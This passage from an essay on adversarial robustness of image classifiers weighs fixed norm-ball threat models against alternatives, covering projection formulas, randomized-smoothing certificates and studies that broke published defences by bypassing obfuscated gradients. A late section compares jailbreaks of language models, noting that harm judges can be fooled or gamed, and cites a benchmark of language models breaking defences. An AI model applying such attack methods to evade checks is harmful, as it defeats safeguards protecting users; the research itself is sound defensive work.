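| Avg method | 54.5% | 30.4% | 51.6 |
| One attack at random | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| One new attack at a time, with penalty | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

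The two scores rank these real networks differently, as they did models A and B. The continually trained network has the best average accuracy, but the max method has the best worst-case accuracy. The gain in average accuracy may not generalise, because training on everything from the start did better on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. But a defender who has already trained a network through the first three stages only needs to run the last update, which took about three and a half hours.

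### Whether a list of attacks is any less arbitrary

The evaluator's choice of attacks can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model C scores 80% under noise and 60% under rotation, while D scores 60% and 70%. C leads on average, 70% to 65%. If the evaluator adds two minor variants of rotation, with the same results, D leads by 67.5% to 65%. Near-duplicates don't affect the worst-case score this way, but one extreme attack can bring every model's worst-case score close to zero. *MultiRobustBench* describes its list as a chosen subset of an infinite number of attacks that preserve the class.

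Developers can also overfit to a list of test attacks. Kang and colleagues ask them not to train on these attacks, but nobody can enforce this, and attacks stop being unforeseen once they are public. Dai and colleagues used all eight of the later test attacks in some of their training experiments, which was legitimate for their purpose but shows how quickly held-out attacks can become training data.

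A single norm ball is a list with one entry, so it has the same two problems. Someone chose that entry, and developers train on it directly. Croce and colleagues note a related problem, that researchers had tested attacks on the same few networks so often that some attacks may have overfitted to those networks. Held-out attacks at least make overfitting visible, as in the falling right-hand column of Kang and colleagues' results.

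The list of image changes is easier to justify if it comes from a stated use. A team that runs a content filter can start with cropping, borders, re-filming and drawn lines, hold back a few of these for testing, and add any changes it later finds in uploads that got past the filter. People can check that each change leaves the content recognisable. But results from such a list are harder to compare with other teams' results than those from one common benchmark.

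Testing a model on held-out attacks still leaves some risk. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues recommended such tests as more reliable than measuring worst-case robustness, since later attacks had repeatedly overturned claims based on those measurements. But they warned that testing on random held-out changes would not be enough against an intelligent attacker.

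## The case for keeping a fixed norm ball

A model that withstands a set of held-out attacks may still fail against an attack outside that set. With a norm ball, researchers can search the whole set of allowed changes for a harmful one, and for some classifiers they can prove that none exists. Defenders of the norm ball mostly accept that it matches human vision poorly. They argue that it makes robustness claims checkable, and that a model that fails inside a small enough ball is wrong regardless of one's view of perception.

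### One line for the step, one for the projection

An attack inside a ball repeats two operations. It takes a step that raises the network's loss, then pulls the perturbation back into the ball if it has left. Write g for the gradient, the list of slopes that gives how fast the loss rises with each pixel value, and α for the size of the step. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* gives the standard formulas:

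| Norm | New δ after the steepest step | New δ after projection |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | δ + α × sign(g) | each value of δ, cut off at −ε and ε |
| ℓ2 | δ + α × g / ‖g‖₂ | ε × δ / max(ε, ‖δ‖₂) |

Suppose an image has three values and the gradient is (3, −4, 0). With a step size of α = 2, the ℓ∞ step is (2, −2, 0) and the ℓ2 step is (1.2, −1.6, 0). If the perturbation δ reaches (6, −8, 0) and ε is 5, the ℓ∞ projection returns (5, −5, 0). The ℓ2 projection halves δ to (3, −4, 0) because the length of δ is 10, twice ε.

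Projecting an image onto an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball gives the nearest allowed point exactly and takes almost no time, which matters when adversarial training repeats the step for every image. A learned distance has no exact formula for this projection. When Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximate projections for LPIPS, a learned distance, the same classifier got very different scores. If an attack on a learned distance fails, the network may be robust or the projection may be bad, whereas the exact projection onto an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball rules out the second explanation.

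The ℓ1 norm is less convenient because its steepest step changes only one input value at a time. Researchers usually change several at once and hope that this works. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way resisted the attack used in its training reasonably well, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% when the researchers added other kinds of ℓ1 attack.

Simple steps are also easy to combine. The same paper trains a network against three norms at once by trying each norm's step every time and keeping the one that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, the network withstood all the attacks on 47.0% of images, compared with 40.6% for the "avg" method and 34.9% for "max".

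### Proof by adding noise

When an attack fails, a better one might still have worked. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) removes this doubt for smoothed classifiers. A smoothed classifier can be built from any network. It runs the network on many copies of the picture, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the class that the network gives most often.

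Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the network gives the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5 and the network says "goldfinch" for 90% of the noisy copies, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is at most 0.1. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

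The proof considers the worst case for a network that labels 90% of the noisy copies "goldfinch". The copies form a round cloud centred on the picture, and the cloud moves with the picture. In the worst case, the boundary is flat, at right angles to the attacker's move, and 1.28 standard deviations (0.64) from the centre of the original cloud. If the attacker moves the picture by 0.5, the centre is still 0.14 short of the boundary, and about 61% of the cloud is still "goldfinch". The attacker would have to move the picture by 0.64 to bring that share down to half.

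Cohen and colleagues also prove that an ℓ2 ball is the largest set anyone can certify from these probabilities alone. The ball therefore follows from the shape of the noise, not from a guess about perception. The noise is itself a choice, though, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that uses lopsided noise to certify lopsided regions.

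At the time, smoothing was the only kind of certified defence that anyone had made work on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues tested their version on 500 photographs:

| Radius (ℓ2) | Correct and certified | Correct, unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A radius of 0.5 would let an attacker change a single value by 127 steps out of 255, but a change of that size spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a third of a step per value, less than the rounding in an ordinary image file. The certificates are also slow to produce, at 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds each, and each has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if every copy gets the same answer, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about four times σ.

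Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, which an attack can't provide. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two. Croce and colleagues rank networks by the upper bound because certificates often badly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that weren't trained for certification.

### Defences that failed on their own terms

An exact set of allowed changes also lets outsiders show that a defence doesn't work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proofs, to be robust against an attacker who knows the network's weights. Seven relied mainly on making the gradient useless to the attacker.

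A defender might round every pixel value before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the picture. The network itself is as fragile as before. Athalye and colleagues got around this by rounding as usual when they computed the network's answer but ignoring the rounding when they computed the gradient. For defences that transform the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random transformations.

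They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. On CIFAR-10, at the usual limit of about 8/255, four defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy. Both ImageNet defences fell to 0%. Some of these figures are for defences tested without the adversarial training their designers had proposed adding. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which doesn't hide the gradient, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

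Defenders should have learned to test against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. By 2020 nearly all of them did, but it didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen more defences from leading conferences and, using only existing tools, reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

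In both studies the attackers stayed within the limits that the defenders had chosen, which left little to argue about. In the 2020 study, the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other one didn't reply. By contrast, two studies reached opposite answers on whether the recolouring attack cAdv is imperceptible, and both could be right for their own viewing conditions.

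An exact limit also helps researchers spot a bad evaluation. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs. An attack is broken if it ever fails with unlimited ε, since it could then replace the whole picture. It is also a warning sign if a larger ε makes an attack less successful, or if random guessing inside the ball finds errors that a gradient attack misses. Researchers can run some of these checks with other distances that have a size limit, but they can run none of them if the rule is "any change that looks natural".

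### Making scores comparable

When Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and no easy way to tell which defences worked. RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on every submitted network at the same ε. But the 2020 study of adaptive attacks concluded that they cannot be automated, which directly challenges a leaderboard that relies on automated attacks.

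Croce and colleagues respond by restricting which networks their leaderboard accepts. A network must have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules often just make attacks harder to run. The restriction could exclude good ideas, and they admit that it may bias the leaderboard.

Even so, the standard attack, AutoAttack, can miss adversarial examples. One defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so a small change to the picture alters which ones are kept and the gradient becomes chaotic. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and a simple extra attack with 30 random restarts reduced it to 7.4%. RobustBench now adds a warning whenever an attack that uses no gradients does noticeably better than those that do, and it lists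 the lowest accuracy that anyone has found. I think this is a workable answer to the objection but doesn't refute it, because a defence could still fail in a way that the warning doesn't detect.

A precise task can also be used to test other systems. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language models can break published defences without human help.

The RobustBench website says ℓp robustness still matters because it has "numerous interesting applications", including security, networks that transfer better to new tasks, gradients that people can interpret, robustness to unseen changes and more stable training of image generators. This argument doesn't rely on the ball matching human vision, so if these benefits are real, the ball is useful even if the match is poor.

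The evidence for robustness to unseen changes is mixed. In the project's software guide, an ordinary network scored 74.4% on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy fog, while three ℓ∞-trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. But Croce and colleagues list an ℓ∞-trained network at 82.8% and an ordinary one at 73.5%, averaged over many kinds of corruption. The ℓ∞-trained network was also larger and had extra training data, so the difference can't all be attributed to the norm ball.

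### Why failure inside a small ball is informative

The simplest argument for a fixed norm ball also holds up best against the evidence about human vision. Suppose that no perturbation within ε changes the true label of a picture, and that people give the true label. A model that gives human answers on every picture must then give the same answer throughout the ball, so an attack that changes its answer there shows that it does not give human answers. If no attack succeeds, we learn much less, because the model could still fail on a rotated dog or an invisible change outside the ball. Croce and colleagues therefore describe robustness to small ℓp changes as "necessary but not sufficient".

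The argument doesn't assume that people see all changes in the ball as equally large, or that the ball contains every harmless change. It also applies to rival threat models, because if a set of harmless changes contains the ball, robust accuracy on that set can't be higher than on the ball. Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptually trained network got most CIFAR-10 images wrong at 8/255, so it fails a requirement that follows from the goal of its training, at least where the label stays the same.

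Everything therefore depends on that premise, and it holds at some radii but not others:

- On MNIST it fails at 0.3 and collapses at 0.4, where a person with an image editor can turn most digits into others.
- On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it holds for most pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on their network made about 7% of the test set invalid, and an attacker who set out to fool people might find more.
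- On ImageNet at 4/255 it is safer. People in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment rarely noticed such changes, and a change that people don't notice can't alter what they see.
- On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 length of 0.5 it is probably safe too, since people in Borji's small pilot began to struggle at about ten times that length. But nobody there was trying to find the worst change for people at 0.5.

Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and Athalye and colleagues point out that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. An unnoticeable change to an image still shouldn't cause that mistake, but a count of all errors gives it the same weight as mistaking a dog for a truck.

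Medical scans are a different kind of exception. A program that finds cancer from signs no radiologist can see might lose those signs under an invisible perturbation. It would then fail the test but still find more cancers than radiologists on unaltered scans. Failure would show that the program isn't human-like, which was never a requirement, and that someone who can tamper with the scans can fool it.

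### Networks still fail the simple test

The test is still useful because networks don't pass it easily at these radii. These are the best scores in the model tables from Croce and colleagues, whose newest entries date from 2024. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Test | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
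| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary networks score 0% under attack on both CIFAR-10 tests and on ImageNet. I would take the ImageNet result most seriously, because the premise is fairly safe there and the best network still loses about 19 percentage points to changes that people mostly can't see. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 1,900 errors in 10,000 remain after the invalid images are removed, and people could label those pictures.

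*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out how odd it is that a network can beat people on ordinary test images but drop to random guessing after a small perturbation, far below what even an uninformed person would score. Robust accuracy therefore measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy doesn't.

### What happens without an exact definition

Research on language models suggests what the field would lose if it abandoned the fixed norm ball without an equally exact replacement. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on image classifiers with jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards.

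A program can check that a change to an image is within ε and that the classifier's label is wrong, but evaluating a jailbreak requires deciding whether the text is harmful. Researchers first searched the text for fixed phrases and now mostly use another language model to classify it. That model makes mistakes, and attackers can fool it too. A developer could even build the same model into the defence and block whatever it classifies as harmful, which would give the defence a perfect score without necessarily making it safe.

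The set of attacks on a language model has no boundary, since any prompt is allowed. Automated searches work poorly on text, and people writing prompts by hand still find stronger attacks, so nobody has a good estimate of the worst case. Companies also update their models without notice, so two teams may be testing different systems.

Learned perceptual distances have a mild version of the judge problem, because a classifier can look far more robust when its own activations define the distance.

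Rando and colleagues also describe the opposing view that the ball was always a toy problem and the field has finally moved on to real security problems. They accept that attacks on badly defined problems can be worth publishing when the harm is clear. But for scientific understanding, they want researchers to work on narrow, formal problems, as the field did with ℓp balls. They think researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

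I find this argument convincing for exact definitions in general, but less so for the norm ball in particular. Other definitions are also exact, such as "any rotation up to 30 degrees and any shift up to 3 pixels", a fixed list of attacks at fixed strengths, or a limit on projected displacement, whose allowed set is also convex. The ball's advantages over these are exact projection that takes little compute, a well-developed theory of proofs and a decade of comparable scores. But Rando and colleagues themselves say that the ball problem remains largely unsolved after that decade of precise work.

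### Where the defence falls short

Although a necessary condition makes a good test, it can be a bad training target. A developer who trains a network only to pass the test may get one that keeps its answer by ignoring features people use. On MNIST, even training at small radii made networks agree less with people on altered digits, so choosing a safe radius does not fully solve the problem. Higher robust accuracy does not reliably bring a network closer to people either, since it did not predict human agreement among the networks that Reznik and colleagues tested.

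A precise guarantee about the wrong set of images can also give users false confidence. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that exceed the certified ℓp limit but that people don't notice. The network mislabels the altered picture, and the certification program still certifies the result. The certificate is mathematically valid, but it guarantees only that pictures near the altered one get the same label, not that the label is correct. A user who assumed that a certified label was safe to trust would be worse off than one who had no certificate.

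Defenders can fairly reply that it is at least clear what the ball leaves out. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use. That warning is easy to overlook when a leaderboard ranks models by a single percentage.

### Keeping the ball and adding to it

The easiest improvement is to keep the radii small and choose them by testing people instead of copying earlier papers. The tests should include attacks designed to fool people, because attacks on a network may miss the changes that matter most to human viewers. Reporting accuracy at several radii, say 2, 4 and 8 steps, would also let readers discount the result at the largest radius if they doubt its labels. This would take little extra work, since the same attack code works at every radius.

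Removing invalid images takes more work. Bartoldson and colleagues had to look at every picture that their network got wrong, and a different network would produce different pictures. If every new entry needed this check, the leaderboard would lose much of the convenience that justifies it. A benchmark could instead drop a fixed list of fragile test images, but an image whose label is still correct after one attack may be mislabeled after another. A reasonable compromise would be to check only the networks near the top by hand, where a few percentage points decide the ranking and invalid images are most likely to matter.

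The ball score should also appear beside tests that involve people, but using it as a filter would be a mistake. In Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison, the network that did best on the eight held-out attacks did badly in the ImageNet ball, so a developer who first required a high ball score would have rejected that network.

The human-based tests should include images whose true label has changed, because no score inside a label-preserving ball can reveal excessive invariance. For example, the MNIST network proven robust within a radius of 0.4 had an excellent score inside the ball but disagreed with people about most of the digits altered by hand.
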